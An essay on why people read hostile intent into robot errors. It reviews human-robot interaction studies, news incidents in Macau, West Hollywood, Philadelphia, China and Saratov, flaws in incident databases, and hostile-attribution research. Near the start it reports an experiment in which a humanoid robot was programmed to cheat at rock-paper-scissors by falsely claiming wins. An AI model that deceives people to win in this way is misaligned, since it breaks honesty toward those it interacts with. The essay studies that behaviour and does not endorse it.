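Some errors look much more deliberate than others. *Exploring the Influence of Human-Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors*, a short 2025 position paper by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, brings together several experiments on this. In one, published in 2010, Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot that either played fairly, announced that it had won when it had lost, or changed its gesture to win. People who played against a cheating robot rated the game as less fair and honest and attributed more intent to the robot.

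The players were right about this. The experimenters had programmed the robot to win by cheating, although they only wanted to see how players would react. The experiment therefore shows that people notice when a robot breaks a rule to its own advantage, not that they see cheating where there is none. It also suggests that an innocent fault might look deliberate if the robot seems to benefit from it. A delivery robot that misjudges a gap and cuts in front of a pedestrian seems to gain something, as the cheating robot did, and an observer may find it hard to believe that the robot made a mistake.

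*Effects of erring behavior in a human-robot joint musical task* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2021) compared two errors that gave the robot no advantage. People played melodies together with iCub, a humanoid robot, which made errors in 60% of the repetitions. For half the participants, it pressed a wrong key, as a human player might. For the other half, it stopped partway through the tune and alternated between two keys in an endless loop. A questionnaire at the start and end of the session measured how readily participants treated a robot as an intentional agent. Those who had seen the loop did so less readily afterwards. Esposito and colleagues take this to mean that people attributed the loop to a fault in the machine, while the wrong key did not change their view of the robot as an agent.

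The questionnaire was about the robot in general, so we don't know whether anyone thought it had pressed the wrong key on purpose. Still, the result suggests that intentionality bias has limits, and that people may be less likely to suspect intent when a machine's failure is clearly mechanical. A robot that bumps against the same kerb ten times is obviously stuck, whereas one that lurches once towards a passer-by and then carries on normally shows no clear sign of a fault. Repetition may not always help, because people can get used to a pattern. Esposito and colleagues cite work by Imamura and colleagues in which people who couldn't follow a robot's complex behaviour inferred intentions from it, and then took a break in the pattern as deliberate opposition.

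The robots in most of these studies looked like people, so it is hard to tell whether the error or the body caused the suspicion. Esposito and colleagues wrote that no study had yet directly compared a humanoid and a mechanical robot making the same error. They expected the humanoid's error to look more deliberate and the mechanical robot's more like an accident or a result of its design.

Zerka had already made a similar comparison in a dissertation that they don't cite. Participants read identical sentences about mishaps, under a picture of either a mechanical robot or a humanoid. On a scale of human likeness from 0 to 100, the mechanical robot scored 16 and the humanoid 84. The robot's body made no clear difference to how deliberate the mishaps seemed in either experiment. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because reading about a mishap such as a burnt meal, with a small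 picture of a robot, is a weak substitute for watching the mishap happen.

The evidence that people attribute more of a mind to a robot with a humanlike body is better for robots that are working normally. In *Beyond human-likeness*, Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of 42 people while they played games against a person, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot and a computer. Participants attributed more of a mind to more humanlike opponents, but how sociable an opponent seemed mattered at least as much. If this also applies when a robot makes an error, a plain box on wheels that greets people might attract as much suspicion as a silent humanoid.

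### What people have heard about the robot

People often know something about a robot before they see it make a mistake, perhaps from a news report or a video. Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, studied how such knowledge affects the way a robot looks to people. They showed 60 people photographs of 36 real humanoid robots with roughly neutral faces, each with an invented story about 18 seconds long. In these stories, one robot taught social skills to people with autism, another assembled orders in a warehouse, and a third reported children to the secret police.

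Participants rated each face before and after hearing the robot's story, on a seven-point scale from very negative to very positive. The three groups of faces got similar ratings at first. Afterwards, participants rated the expressions of robots with bad stories 1.1 points lower than those of robots with neutral stories. Good stories raised the ratings only 0.2 points above those for neutral stories. The researchers varied which story went with which robot, so the faces themselves can't explain the difference.

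Participants might have just given answers that seemed to fit the stories. To check this, Maier and colleagues taught 30 other people similar stories and recorded their brain activity while they looked at the faces. The bad stories changed a response linked to face perception, between about 130 and 180 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is probably too early for someone to be choosing a polite answer. The stories did not change a slightly later response that reflects quick emotional reactions, although similar stories about people do change it. Participants seem to have seen the face as nastier but reacted to it less emotionally than they would have to a person's.

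The 30 participants also rated the robots' behaviour on a scale from −50 (mechanical) to 50 (intentional). The average was −7, slightly on the mechanical side, but robots with bad stories scored about ten points higher than those with neutral ones. So a bad reputation can make a robot seem nastier and more intentional. Someone who has just watched a video of a robot "attacking" a crowd would probably judge the next stumble more harshly, but Maier and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't show these robots having an accident. They also left out five people who strongly doubted the stories, so the results describe people who more or less believed them.

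General attitudes toward robots could have a similar effect, though the evidence is mixed. In Zerka's first experiment, people who disliked the idea of dealing with robots were more likely to call the ambiguous mishaps deliberate. In the second, the link was clear only for obvious accidents, such as slipping on ice, and not for the ambiguous mishaps.

### Hostile intent without much of a mind

Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, found that people attributed less of a mind to a robot that attacked someone than to one that helped. In three experiments with 125, 112 and 129 participants, a care robot met an elderly man who was falling or about to fall. Depending on the version, the robot attacked him, helped him or did nothing. Participants then rated its capacity to plan, feel and be conscious.

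The harmful robot never scored higher on these ratings, and it often scored lower. In the last experiment, which used short animations and included a human attacker for comparison, the attackers scored lower than the helpers on all three capacities. Participants still rated the attack as highly intentional (6.3 out of 7), with no clear difference between the human and robot attackers. Swiderska and Küster compare this to the way people dehumanise human offenders. A bystander can therefore be convinced that a robot meant to hurt someone while considering it a rather stupid machine, so telling them that it has no mind may not reassure them.

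The robot that did nothing may be more relevant to everyday encounters. When participants saw a picture of it standing by while the man was about to fall, they rated its behaviour 4.9 out of 7 for intentionality, about the same as when the robot reached out to help (4.7). A robot that makes a fail-safe stop next to someone in difficulty could look much the same, and a passer-by might think it had decided not to help when it had only halted because a person was in front of it.

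### Do people mean it literally?

An objection to all this evidence is that people who say "the robot did it on purpose" may not mean it literally, just as people don't when they say that the printer hates them. If so, the experiments have measured how people talk about robots rather than what they believe about them.

In July 2022, researchers filmed visitors meeting a Pepper robot at a science museum in Paris, and one exchange shows how a fault can look deliberate. *Playing the Robot's Advocate* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) describes a man who asked the robot for a joke while it was dancing. It told him to say "stop dancing" if he wanted it to stop. He did, and it replied that it couldn't, because it wasn't dancing. Everyone laughed, and someone behind him said the robot was trolling him.

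The speaker was joking along with the others, and Rudaz and Licoppe interpret the remark as a way of keeping the conversation going by treating a baffling reply as if it made sense. Taken literally, the remark would be a clear case of intentionality bias, because it treats a contradiction in the robot's responses as a deliberate tease. In another recording, a child laughed and the robot said "Pardon?", which it was programmed to do whenever it detected a sound but couldn't recognise any words. The adults told the child that she hadn't introduced herself. They used a speech recognition failure to teach her manners, probably without holding any view on whether Pepper cared about her name.

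Questionnaires make this problem worse because they supply the words. Zerka's participants had to choose between "on purpose" and "by accident", and neither describes well a robot that exactly follows a badly written program. Someone who thinks "it was programmed that way" will probably tick "on purpose". Thellman and colleagues left "intention" undefined to avoid influencing the answers, and they acknowledge that people may have understood the word differently when the question was about a robot.

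Ratings can also depend heavily on the format of the question. When Swiderska and Küster described the care robot's attack in writing, participants rated it only 2.9 out of 7 for intentionality, hardly more than when the robot failed to support the man (2.4). When they showed the attack in a picture, with the robot holding a club, the rating was 5.9. The participants were different and the scenes differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is large enough that it would be unwise to treat either number as a measure of what people believe about robots. Written questions may also understate how deliberate an attack looks to someone who sees it.

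However, the objection doesn't account for the early brain response that Maier and colleagues recorded, which is not a figure of speech, though a person can see a hostile expression without believing in a hostile plan. People also tend to drop the shorthand when something depends on the answer, so a person who says the printer hates them will still check the paper tray.

A better test would therefore be to ask people what they expect to happen next and what they would do about it. Someone who really thinks that a robot rolled over their foot on purpose should expect it to try again, and should keep away from it even after a technician has replaced a faulty sensor. Someone who said "on purpose" only as shorthand should be satisfied with the repair. Zerka, Edwards and Edwards, and Swiderska and Küster all asked for judgements about an event that was already over, so their results can't distinguish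 belief from shorthand.

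## What happened in the recorded incidents?

People's reactions to a robot, such as kicking it, filming it or complaining to its owner, are better evidence of what they believed than questionnaire answers. Five incidents reported in the press between 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence of this kind, though the cause is uncertain in all of them. In a sixth case, a field study in New York, the researchers drove the robots themselves, so they knew why the robots moved as they did.

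### Macau: a robot behind a woman on her phone

In March 2026, a humanoid robot startled an elderly woman in Macau without touching her. It was a Unitree G1, which is 127 centimetres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, according to International Business Times UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* (2026). Macau Daily Times reported that the robot's lights alarmed her when she turned round at about 9 p.m.

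An education centre in Macau said its humanoid robot was leaving the area and had to wait because it couldn't get past an elderly woman. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Humanoid Robot Follows Woman at Night in Macau, Prompting Police Response* includes this account, but also states as fact that the robot "chased" a person and began following her as she walked. Audacy's *Police detain humanoid robot*, an American retelling, describes the robot as "following close behind her". Mok wrote in *Robot ‘arrested’ after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau* that it "abruptly appeared behind her".

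These versions conflict less than they seem to, because "following" can mean either being behind someone or moving in order to stay behind them. The robot was following her in the second sense only if it would have changed direction when she did, and nobody has reported evidence of that. The centre's account is plausible, since the G1 has lidar and depth cameras and the centre said it could avoid obstacles, but the centre also had a reason to prefer that account. The police were more cautious. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026), they described only a woman who "suddenly noticed a robot behind her".

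The woman's own understanding of the encounter is also unclear. In a video, she shouts at the robot in Cantonese that it is making her heart race. CBS News translated her next words as "why bother me?", which sounds like an accusation against the robot. International Business Times UK translated them as "what's the point of messing around with this?", which she could equally have meant for whoever brought the robot into the street.

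She felt unwell and went to hospital, where staff found no injury. The head of the centre, Mak Kin Choi, went with her and took her home early the next morning. She made no complaint. The operator, a man in his fifties, told the police that he had been testing the robot for future promotions, and they told him to be more careful. One officer put a hand on the robot's shoulder as they led it away, and people online joked that it was under arrest. The police said they "did not seize" the robot, and according to Mok they returned it to the operator. But Lusa's *Macau* (2026), a Portuguese news agency report, states that they removed it to prevent further incidents.

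Two lawmakers, Chao Ka Chon and Kou Ngon Seng, raised the case in the Legislative Assembly two weeks later. In their speech, published in Chinese as *把握具身智能發展機遇 強化人型機械人安全監管 規範社區應用場景* (2026), they called for compulsory registration and liability insurance, limits on where and how fast robots may walk, and an emergency stop. They also proposed requiring operators to notify the authorities before promotional events, as drone operators do, and banning any operation or display that frightens the public. They warned of system failures and faulty algorithms, although nobody had claimed that this robot malfunctioned.

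An operator would find it hard to follow a ban on frightening people, because the same robot can frighten one person and please another. Mak said the centre had shown its robot at tourist sites, including the Ruins of St. Paul's, for six months and that people had mostly liked it. Tourists go to such places to look at things, but this woman was on a residential street at night with her back to the robot.

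It is unclear whether the software or the operator made the robot stop, or why it raised both arms while she was shouting. Some viewers took this for a comic surrender, but it could have been a preprogrammed gesture or the operator's attempt to calm her down.

### West Hollywood: a robot that kept getting in the way

Mark Chaney has cerebral palsy and uses a mobility scooter for longer distances. On 12 September 2025, he was riding it along a pavement in West Hollywood when a Serve delivery robot repeatedly swerved into his path, which he filmed on his phone. As he accelerated to get round the robot, it stopped suddenly and his scooter ran into it, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*, a republished Los Angeles Times article.

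Serve said it had examined the incident and found that a system designed to "predict pedestrians' intentions and yield right of way" had instead made the robot obstruct Chaney. The robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its "fail-safe state". If this is right, Chaney and the robot may have kept moving to the same side, as two people sometimes do in a corridor.

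The stop was safe only if a stationary robot can't hurt anyone. That assumption is reasonable for someone walking towards the robot, but poor for someone on a scooter speeding up close behind it. At two metres per second, a rider who takes one second to react covers two metres before starting to brake.

Chaney said the robot's movement "just seemed really intentional" because it blocked him wherever he went. On Serve's account, the robot was swerving in response to him, and would presumably have driven straight on if he hadn't been there. But he may have mistaken its failed attempts to get out of his way for attempts to block him, since the two look much alike from a scooter.

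His later actions suggest that he blamed the company more than the robot. He asked Serve to set up an accessibility council and said he wanted to hold the company accountable for the robot's design. Both are reasonable responses to a badly designed machine, whether or not the robot "meant" to block him.

The video got more than 26 million views on TikTok and Instagram in less than two weeks, and many viewers decided that Chaney was the one with bad intentions. One commenter wrote, in a comment with more than 1,800 likes, that he had collided with the robot "on purpose". Others said he wanted a payout or mocked his disability, and he received death threats. He denied wanting to sue anyone. The hostile comments quoted in the article came from a television station's post, while commenters on his own TikTok account were mostly sympathetic and often angry with Serve. Around the same time, somebody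 filmed another Serve robot blocking a fire engine in Hollywood. Serve said it regretted the collision and would improve its robots' navigation.

In his first account, Chaney told the media company Storyful that after he hit the robot, "it backed into me", as KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) reported. Serve's published explanation doesn't cover this. Reversing would be hard to reconcile with the robot having stopped completely and stayed there, though it might have begun a new manoeuvre or bounced back after the impact. Nobody has said whether a remote supervisor was watching or intervened. Chaney said his scooter had not worked properly since.

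### Philadelphia: a bump, a kick and ten phone calls

A delivery robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington, 25, from behind at a street corner in central Philadelphia at about 7:50 one evening in spring 2026. The robot was making deliveries for Uber and belonged to Avride, which had introduced its robots to the city in March. She kicked it. "It kept coming at me, like once or twice more," she said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*. She walked away with a scratch when the traffic light changed, and the robot didn't follow.

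Avride said the robot had made "minor contact" while completing a turn it had already begun. That would explain the first bump, and perhaps a second if the robot kept turning. It doesn't explain why a robot whose sensors work in the dark would touch a person and then keep moving towards her. Avride said it had taken measures to make similar contacts less likely, but didn't specify them in the published comments.

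This case is not a clear example of a hostile reading, because the kick was a reflex and she didn't see the robot before it hit her, so she had hardly any time to infer a goal. Although "It kept coming at me" sounds like a description of an attacker, the newspaper reports that the episode felt to her like a malfunction that somebody ought to know about. She was worried about children, old people and people with limited mobility, because the robot was sturdier than she had expected. Avride gives its weight as about 150 pounds (68 kilograms), as much as many adults.

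Reporting it took her about ten calls and half a day. The person who answered at Uber didn't seem to know that the robots were in Philadelphia. Avride offered to inform its insurer, although she said she wasn't making a claim. The state's consumer protection bureau sent her to the city parking authority, which regulates Uber's cars but not the robots. PennDOT, the state transport department, was the agency responsible, and it requires companies to report incidents within 24 hours. Avride had done so, and PennDOT said it was the first such report in Pennsylvania.

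Video of the bump may exist. An operator on the city's information line suggested she file a police report to get it, but she thought that would waste police time. Without the video, outsiders can't check whether the robot approached her again after the kick or was still finishing the same turn.

### A festival in China: a lunge at the barrier

In February 2025 a Unitree H1, a larger humanoid than the one in Macau, walked up to a crowd barrier at a festival and jerked toward the people behind it. The robot nearly headbutted an elderly woman, according to the robotics researchers Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska, whose article ScienceAlert republished. Staff pulled the robot away, and there were no reports of injuries.

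Sources disagree even about where the incident happened. Strathearn and Sobolewska place it at a lantern festival in Taishan, in the southern province of Guangdong. NDTV's *AI Robot Attacks Crowd At China Festival* (2025) places it in Tianjin, in the north, on 9 February. tech360.tv's *Humanoid Robot’s Sudden Movement at Chinese Spring Festival Sparks Safety Debate* (2025) places it during the Spring Festival Gala on China's state television.

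The third version is probably a mix-up. H1 robots did dance in the television gala, but Asia Business Daily dates that broadcast to 29 January, eleven days before the date NDTV gives for the lunge, and treats the two as separate events. Choosing between Taishan and Tianjin is harder. More outlets name Tianjin, but news sites often copy one another, so that is weak evidence. Strathearn and Sobolewska's knowledge of robots doesn't help establish where the video was shot. The location can't be settled without a statement from the organisers or the original recording.

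The lunge has two innocent explanations. The robot may have tripped. When a two-legged machine starts to fall forward, it has to step forward quickly to stay upright, and that step can look like a charge to a person standing in front of it. The robot may instead have malfunctioned. Asia Business Daily reported that the manufacturer called the incident an accident caused by "program settings or sensor errors".

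The malfunction explanation has slightly better support because it comes from a company that could have examined the robot. But "settings or sensor errors" covers two different faults, and it reads more like a list of possibilities than the result of an investigation. The idea that the robot tripped is so far only a suggestion from people who watched the video. Both explanations could be true, since a robot with badly chosen settings may be more likely to stumble.

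Strathearn and Sobolewska note that people usually steer the H1 with a handheld joystick, so a clumsy or deliberate command could also have sent it towards the barrier. They argue that robots are a long way from being able to attack anyone intentionally, and that the press was wrong to blame AI. Their argument doesn't rule out a deliberate act by the operator, and they don't claim to know what the operator did.

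Many viewers nevertheless took the lunge for an attack, and NDTV's headline gave the internet's reaction as "So it begins." A woman who sees a metal head coming at her has good reason to step back, whatever the cause. People watching at home were in no danger and could have waited for an explanation, although it would have taken a long time to come.

### Saratov: the shop robot that kicked

At the end of August 2026, a man in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, offered his hand to Syoma, a humanoid robot that the shop presents as a technology adviser. The robot did not respond, so he pushed it. *Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed* (Guevara, 2026) reports that the robot then took up a fighting stance and kicked at him, and that staff switched it off. The man dodged the kick, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (*俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍*, 2026).

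The shop posted the security camera footage itself. It wrote in the caption that Syoma had "lost control and tried to attack a shopper", that the cause was a mystery, and that the robot was undergoing "an emotional reset". It added that the shopper had left with a mild scare and "perhaps a new iPhone". The video passed nine million views on Instagram within days.

That caption reads like an advertisement, and many people suspected a stunt. The woman behind the counter also hardly reacted, which Jin (2026) mentions as another reason for suspicion in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*, an article on a Russian technology site. This is weak evidence, because someone who works next to a robot every day may be used to it or know that it can't kick very hard. In early September the shop had still not said whether the cause was a fault, a remote operator or a plan to attract attention.

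The form of the movement is an inconclusive clue to its cause. A robot that loses its balance after a push would likely step, sway or throw out its arms, which viewers could easily take for aggression. Loss of balance might explain the small hop that 新京报 describes before the kick, but it explains a fighting stance less well. The kick could have come from one of the martial arts routines that robot makers program for shows. Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026), a Slovenian report on the Saratov video, mentions one such show in the Chinese city of Urumqi a few weeks earlier, where a robot performing a roundhouse kick accidentally hit a child in the stomach.

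If Syoma's kick was also a stored routine, something must have started it. The shop might have programmed the robot to kick when pushed, or someone might have pressed a button, as a joke or by arrangement with the man in black. In either case, the kick would have been deliberate on somebody's part. The software might also have started the wrong routine by mistake, which would make the kick an accident. The footage doesn't show which explanation is right, or even whether anyone was controlling the robot, as Ameesha S (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store*.

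People online took the robot's side surprisingly often. One wrote that the customer had pushed first and the robot had defended itself. Another thought it had tried to stay calm before giving in to its anger, though it had only stood still for a few seconds. Most of these comments were jokes, and they don't show that anyone believed the robot was angry. But they do follow the order of events. A kick right after a push looks like retaliation, and viewers might have found the same kick much harder to explain if nobody had touched the robot.

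### Astor Place: bins on wheels

In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) describe what happened when two rubbish bins drove around Astor Place, a busy plaza in Manhattan. Each was an ordinary 32-gallon barrel on a base made from a recycled hoverboard, with a 360-degree camera at the rim. The blue one was for recycling and the grey one for other rubbish. Two researchers sat at the edge of the seating area and steered the bins by joystick, without telling anyone or using signs or leaflets. They were supposed to offer the bins to people who might have rubbish to throw away, and to avoid accelerating towards anyone at close range.

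The bins were out for a total of ten hours, on weekday afternoons over two weeks in autumn 2022. The team counted 274 interactions in the onboard video, roughly one every two minutes. A colleague interviewed 65 people or groups afterwards.

A girl who had stopped to watch the bins asked a man nearby whose they were, but he didn't know. When the grey bin got stuck and the blue one bumped it to free it, she asked, "Are they fighting?" A woman who had used the bins earlier then came up and asked the grey one whether she could put her rubbish in. She took its approach as a yes, thanked it, and told it to stop hitting its friend.

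The cause is certain because the researchers bumped the bin on purpose to rescue it. The girl correctly noticed that the bump was deliberate, but its purpose was the opposite of what she suggested. She was only asking, and the woman was plainly being playful, so neither of them necessarily believed the bins were fighting. Nobody was frightened, perhaps because neither bin was coming towards them.

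People also misread the bins in friendlier ways. Some took a wobble for a "yes" when the bin was rolling over uneven ground. One girl threw in her rubbish, saw the bin pause and shake, and asked "No?", as if it had turned her down. The team attributes the delay to a technical problem. One person enjoyed being followed "like a dog". These people inferred intent from evidence as thin as that of people who see a threat, and most of them ended up liking the bins.

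One man followed the grey bin, pointed at it and asked passers-by, with an expletive, who was doing this. One of them said, "I love them." He then walked up to the bin, pulled it over by its side, went a few steps and looked back.

Bu and colleagues assume that the man in the recording associated the bins with surveillance. He may have, since 14 of the people interviewed raised privacy concerns about the cameras, which were in fact recording. But nobody interviewed him, and the motor drowned out most of what he said. He might equally have been angry about jobs, the city or being the subject of a joke. The recording does show that he wanted to know who was responsible for the bins and did not find out, although the people steering them were sitting nearby. Nothing suggests that he thought the bin itself meant him harm.

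The study has an advantage over the press cases because its cameras recorded ordinary encounters as well as dramatic ones. But it doesn't report how many of the 274 interactions were hostile, so the rate can't be calculated. Bu and colleagues chose the clips they describe in detail to illustrate how people work out what a robot is doing, not as a representative sample. The interviews probably make the public sound fonder of the bins than it was, because people who disliked them tended to leave or refuse to talk. Even so, nine people used words such as "freaky", "strange" or "scary".

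The operators could not see or hear what the bins' cameras and microphones picked up, and different people drove on different days. Some of the behaviour that the public attributed to a bin's character therefore came from how a particular researcher drove, or from the operator not hearing what someone had said.

### How good are the records?

Four of the five press cases became known through a video that spread online, and videos spread when something dramatic happens in them. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people startled by a robot shout at it or hit it, and that footage of them is 50 times as likely to go viral as footage of everyone else. Their share of the viral videos would be

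(0.02 × 50) / (0.02 × 50 + 0.98) ≈ 0.51

About half of the viral cases would then involve a confrontation, even though confrontations hardly ever happen. The real numbers are unknown, but it is fairly clear that viral cases make confrontations look more common than they are. A collection like this one can show how a misreading unfolds but not how common it is.

The Philadelphia case is the exception, and it became public because one person was unusually persistent. Gordon-Washington suspected that many people would have given up, which would make official counts too low. Avride has no public figures on incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Chicago resident's petition against pavement robots has collected more than 1,000 entries in its "incidents" field. However, people who sign such a petition are not a neutral sample. The US federal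 consumer safety regulator suggested asking the road safety regulator, which replied that a pavement robot is not a motor vehicle.

Most of what is known about the causes comes from companies with something at stake. The education centre, Avride and Unitree all gave explanations that involved no intent to harm. These may well be true, but the companies would probably have said the same if they weren't. Serve's explanation deserves somewhat more trust because the company admitted that its own safety system had caused the obstruction. The Saratov shop had the opposite incentive, since a mysterious attack brought it more attention than a loose cable would have.

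The machines' logs could settle many of these questions. A useful log would record what the sensors detected, which path the software had planned, what the operator commanded and when the motors responded. It could show whether Avride's robot detected a person after the first bump, and whether anyone commanded Syoma to kick. The published accounts of the five press cases include no such data. Serve said it had examined its incident but gave only its conclusion, so outsiders cannot check it.

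Incident databases sometimes repeat headlines without correcting them. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, holds a copy of the Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025), which puts "attacks" in quotation marks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor with summaries that it labels as AI-generated. Its entry on the same event, *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, drops the quotation marks and states that the robot "malfunctioned and attacked" someone who had offered it a handshake. The entry also gives the location as Tianjin without mentioning that this is disputed.

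In a 2025 video from a Chinese factory, a Unitree H1 robot hanging from a test frame began to flail its arms, and two engineers dodged the blows until one of them switched it off. heise online's *Malfunction*, a German technology report, attributes this to a probable error in the code and notes that nobody was hurt, though some commenters thought the robot was being deliberately aggressive. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) describes the robot as having "unexpectedly attacked an engineer", but attributes the movements to badly tuned algorithms meant to rebalance the machine.

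Both entries use the word "malfunction", so a careful reader can discount the word "attacked". But someone who searches the database for robot attacks, or counts its headlines, will miss the mention of a malfunction and may conclude that humanoids have started assaulting people.

Some entries are confused in more basic ways. The OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) is nominally about a robot conference in Beijing, but its explanation of why it counts as an incident describes tampered battery labels and a shop robot, apparently the one in Saratov, that reacted aggressively to a push. It calls the event staged but, in the same sentence, refers to the harm caused by the robot's "malfunctioning behavior", although a robot in a staged event was probably doing what somebody wanted.

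## How does a misreading turn into conflict?

A hostile reading does little damage until somebody acts on it. The machine does something ambiguous, and a person takes it as hostile and acts defensively. The machine then responds, and if its response seems to prove the person right, the trouble grows.

Suppose a delivery robot is waiting behind a man on a narrow pavement until there is room to pass. He turns round, decides that it is following him, and steps towards the wall with his bag held out in front of him. The robot's software detects a new gap, plans a path through it and steers the robot towards the wall as well. The man takes this as proof that the robot is following him, and he kicks it.

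No study appears to have followed people from a machine's ambiguous behaviour, through a hostile reading of it, to conflict. Good video evidence shows robots behaving ambiguously in public, and many studies link hostile readings to aggression among children. Most evidence about what happens when a machine responds to someone already suspicious of it is anecdotal.

### Most encounters stop early

In one of the airport recordings by Brown and colleagues, a couple and a mother with her child were crossing a hall when a cleaning robot stopped directly in front of them. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way before they reached it. Everyone stopped, and after a few seconds the travellers began to walk round the robot on both sides. It then set off again into the path of the mother and child. She had to pull the child along, almost at a run, and the robot turned slightly,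 "seemingly trying to intercept them".

In another recording, a robot headed for a gap in a café queue. The people moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and wiggled from side to side. It then turned straight towards one of them before going round the whole group.

Brown and colleagues describe confusion and amusement, not fear or anger, even though these robots obstructed people who were making room for them, which ought to confirm a suspicion of hostility. An airport may be an unusually reassuring place to meet a robot, since the one there was mopping the floor in plain view, and cleaning staff and researchers with cameras were close by. The researchers also selected clips that showed interesting problems, so we can't tell from them how often people react badly.

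People who suspect a robot may avoid it. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people reject free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. It calls the hidden catches they suspect "phantom costs", and these can be imaginary. Someone who refuses a gift gives the robot nothing to respond to, so no conflict follows. Many people who distrust a robot in the street can avoid conflict just as easily by walking away.

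People can also attack a robot without reading it as hostile, so an attack is weak evidence of what the person believed. In *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), an experiment on verbal abuse of virtual robots, participants were more aggressive the less mind they attributed to the robot. This suggests that abuse isn't mainly a defence against a machine that seems to be scheming. It doesn't rule out self-defence in other settings, because a virtual robot can't physically hurt anyone, and Swiderska and Küster found that people can see an attack as intentional while attributing little mind to the attacker. Some children interfere with robots because they have discovered that they can play with the sensors, and some adults damage robots for political reasons.

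### From hostile readings to aggression

Most of what psychologists know about how a hostile reading leads to aggression comes from research on children. In an experiment published in 1980, the psychologist Kenneth Dodge had schoolboys work on a puzzle that another boy, whom they never saw, appeared to spoil. When the other boy's intent was unclear, boys without a reputation for aggression tended to react as if the damage were accidental, but boys with one tended to react as if it were deliberate, a pattern called hostile attribution bias.

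Researchers now usually measure the bias by telling a child a story in which another child causes harm for unclear reasons, then asking what the other child intended. Dodge and others theorized that children who often see hostility in such cases are more likely to hit back, either to defend themselves or to retaliate.

The theory also includes a loop in which aggressive children get into more trouble with other children, which leaves them fewer chances to learn that others often mean no harm. Similarly, a person who kicks every robot that comes near might never see one drive past harmlessly.

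Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, measured the link between attributing hostile intent to others and behaving aggressively. *Hostile attribution of intent and aggressive behavior* (Orobio de Castro, Veerman and colleagues, 2002) covered research up to the start of 1998 and found an effect size, *d*, of 0.35. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) extended this to 111 studies with 29,272 participants and found an effect size of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.39.

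The figure *d* is the gap between the averages of two groups, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.33 means that a randomly chosen aggressive child will see more hostile intent than a randomly chosen non-aggressive child about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. The link is real but modest, so it can't be used to predict which child will start a fight.

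Results varied widely between studies. For most kinds of story, whether children read them, heard them or watched them on video, *d* was between 0.23 and 0.44. When a real child provoked them in person, it was 1.33, or about 83% on the same scale. Verhoef and colleagues think the bias matters most when people are emotionally involved. That is plausible, but the 1.33 comes from only three results in two studies. When children played a computer game against a supposed opponent, *d* was just 0.36, perhaps because blocking a rival is a normal part of a racing game.

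The link was also stronger among aggressive children whom other children had rejected (0.61) than among aggressive children in general (0.30). It did not clearly depend on whether the child knew the person who had provoked them.

If these patterns carry over to robots, the written questionnaires in most robot studies will understate the link, because a robot in the street is a live provocation. The robot being a stranger would not matter much. But an adult facing a machine differs from a child facing a classmate in several ways. For example, retaliating against a classmate makes some sense if it teaches them a lesson, but much less against a robot that will behave exactly the same way tomorrow.

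The pooled figures also can't show whether the bias leads to aggression or the other way round, because Verhoef and colleagues only included studies that measured both at the same time. They cite other evidence that the bias contributes to aggression, including studies that followed children over time and experiments that tried to change children's attributions.

Nobody seems to have tested whether adults with a stronger hostile attribution bias are more aggressive towards robots. A direct test would measure the bias in a group of adults, have a robot get in each person's way, and record who walks round it and who pushes it. It is a reasonable guess that people who readily see hostility in others also see it in machines, and that a few of them act on it.

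### Two parties who keep giving way

A robot can make a conflict worse while trying to avoid one. Suppose a person and a robot meet head-on in a passage wide enough for two, and both are on the same side. In each round, each of them either switches to the other side or stays put, without knowing what the other will do. If the person switches with probability *p* and the robot with probability *q*, they remain in each other's way when both switch or neither does. The probability of this is

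*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If the person and the robot each switch sides to let the other pass with probability 0.9, they remain blocked when both switch or both stay, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The block then takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.82), or about 5.6 rounds, to clear. If the robot always stays on its side, the block persists only when the person also stays, with probability 0.1, and clears in about 1.1 rounds on average.

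Two stubborn parties, who each switch only 10% of the time, also need 5.6 rounds on average, but they mostly stand still. In nearly all of the polite pair's failed rounds, both have just moved. The person steps to the left, and the robot moves across and is in front of them again. After a few rounds of this, it is natural to conclude, as Mark Chaney did in West Hollywood, that the robot is doing it on purpose.

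Five failed rounds in a row are only weak evidence that a robot is hostile. A hostile robot that copied each of a person's moves perfectly would produce five failures every time. The polite robot produces them with probability 0.82⁵, or about 0.37, so five failures are only 2.7 times as likely with the hostile robot. If one robot in 10,000 is hostile, as in the earlier illustrations, five failures raise the chance that this one is hostile to about one in 3,700.

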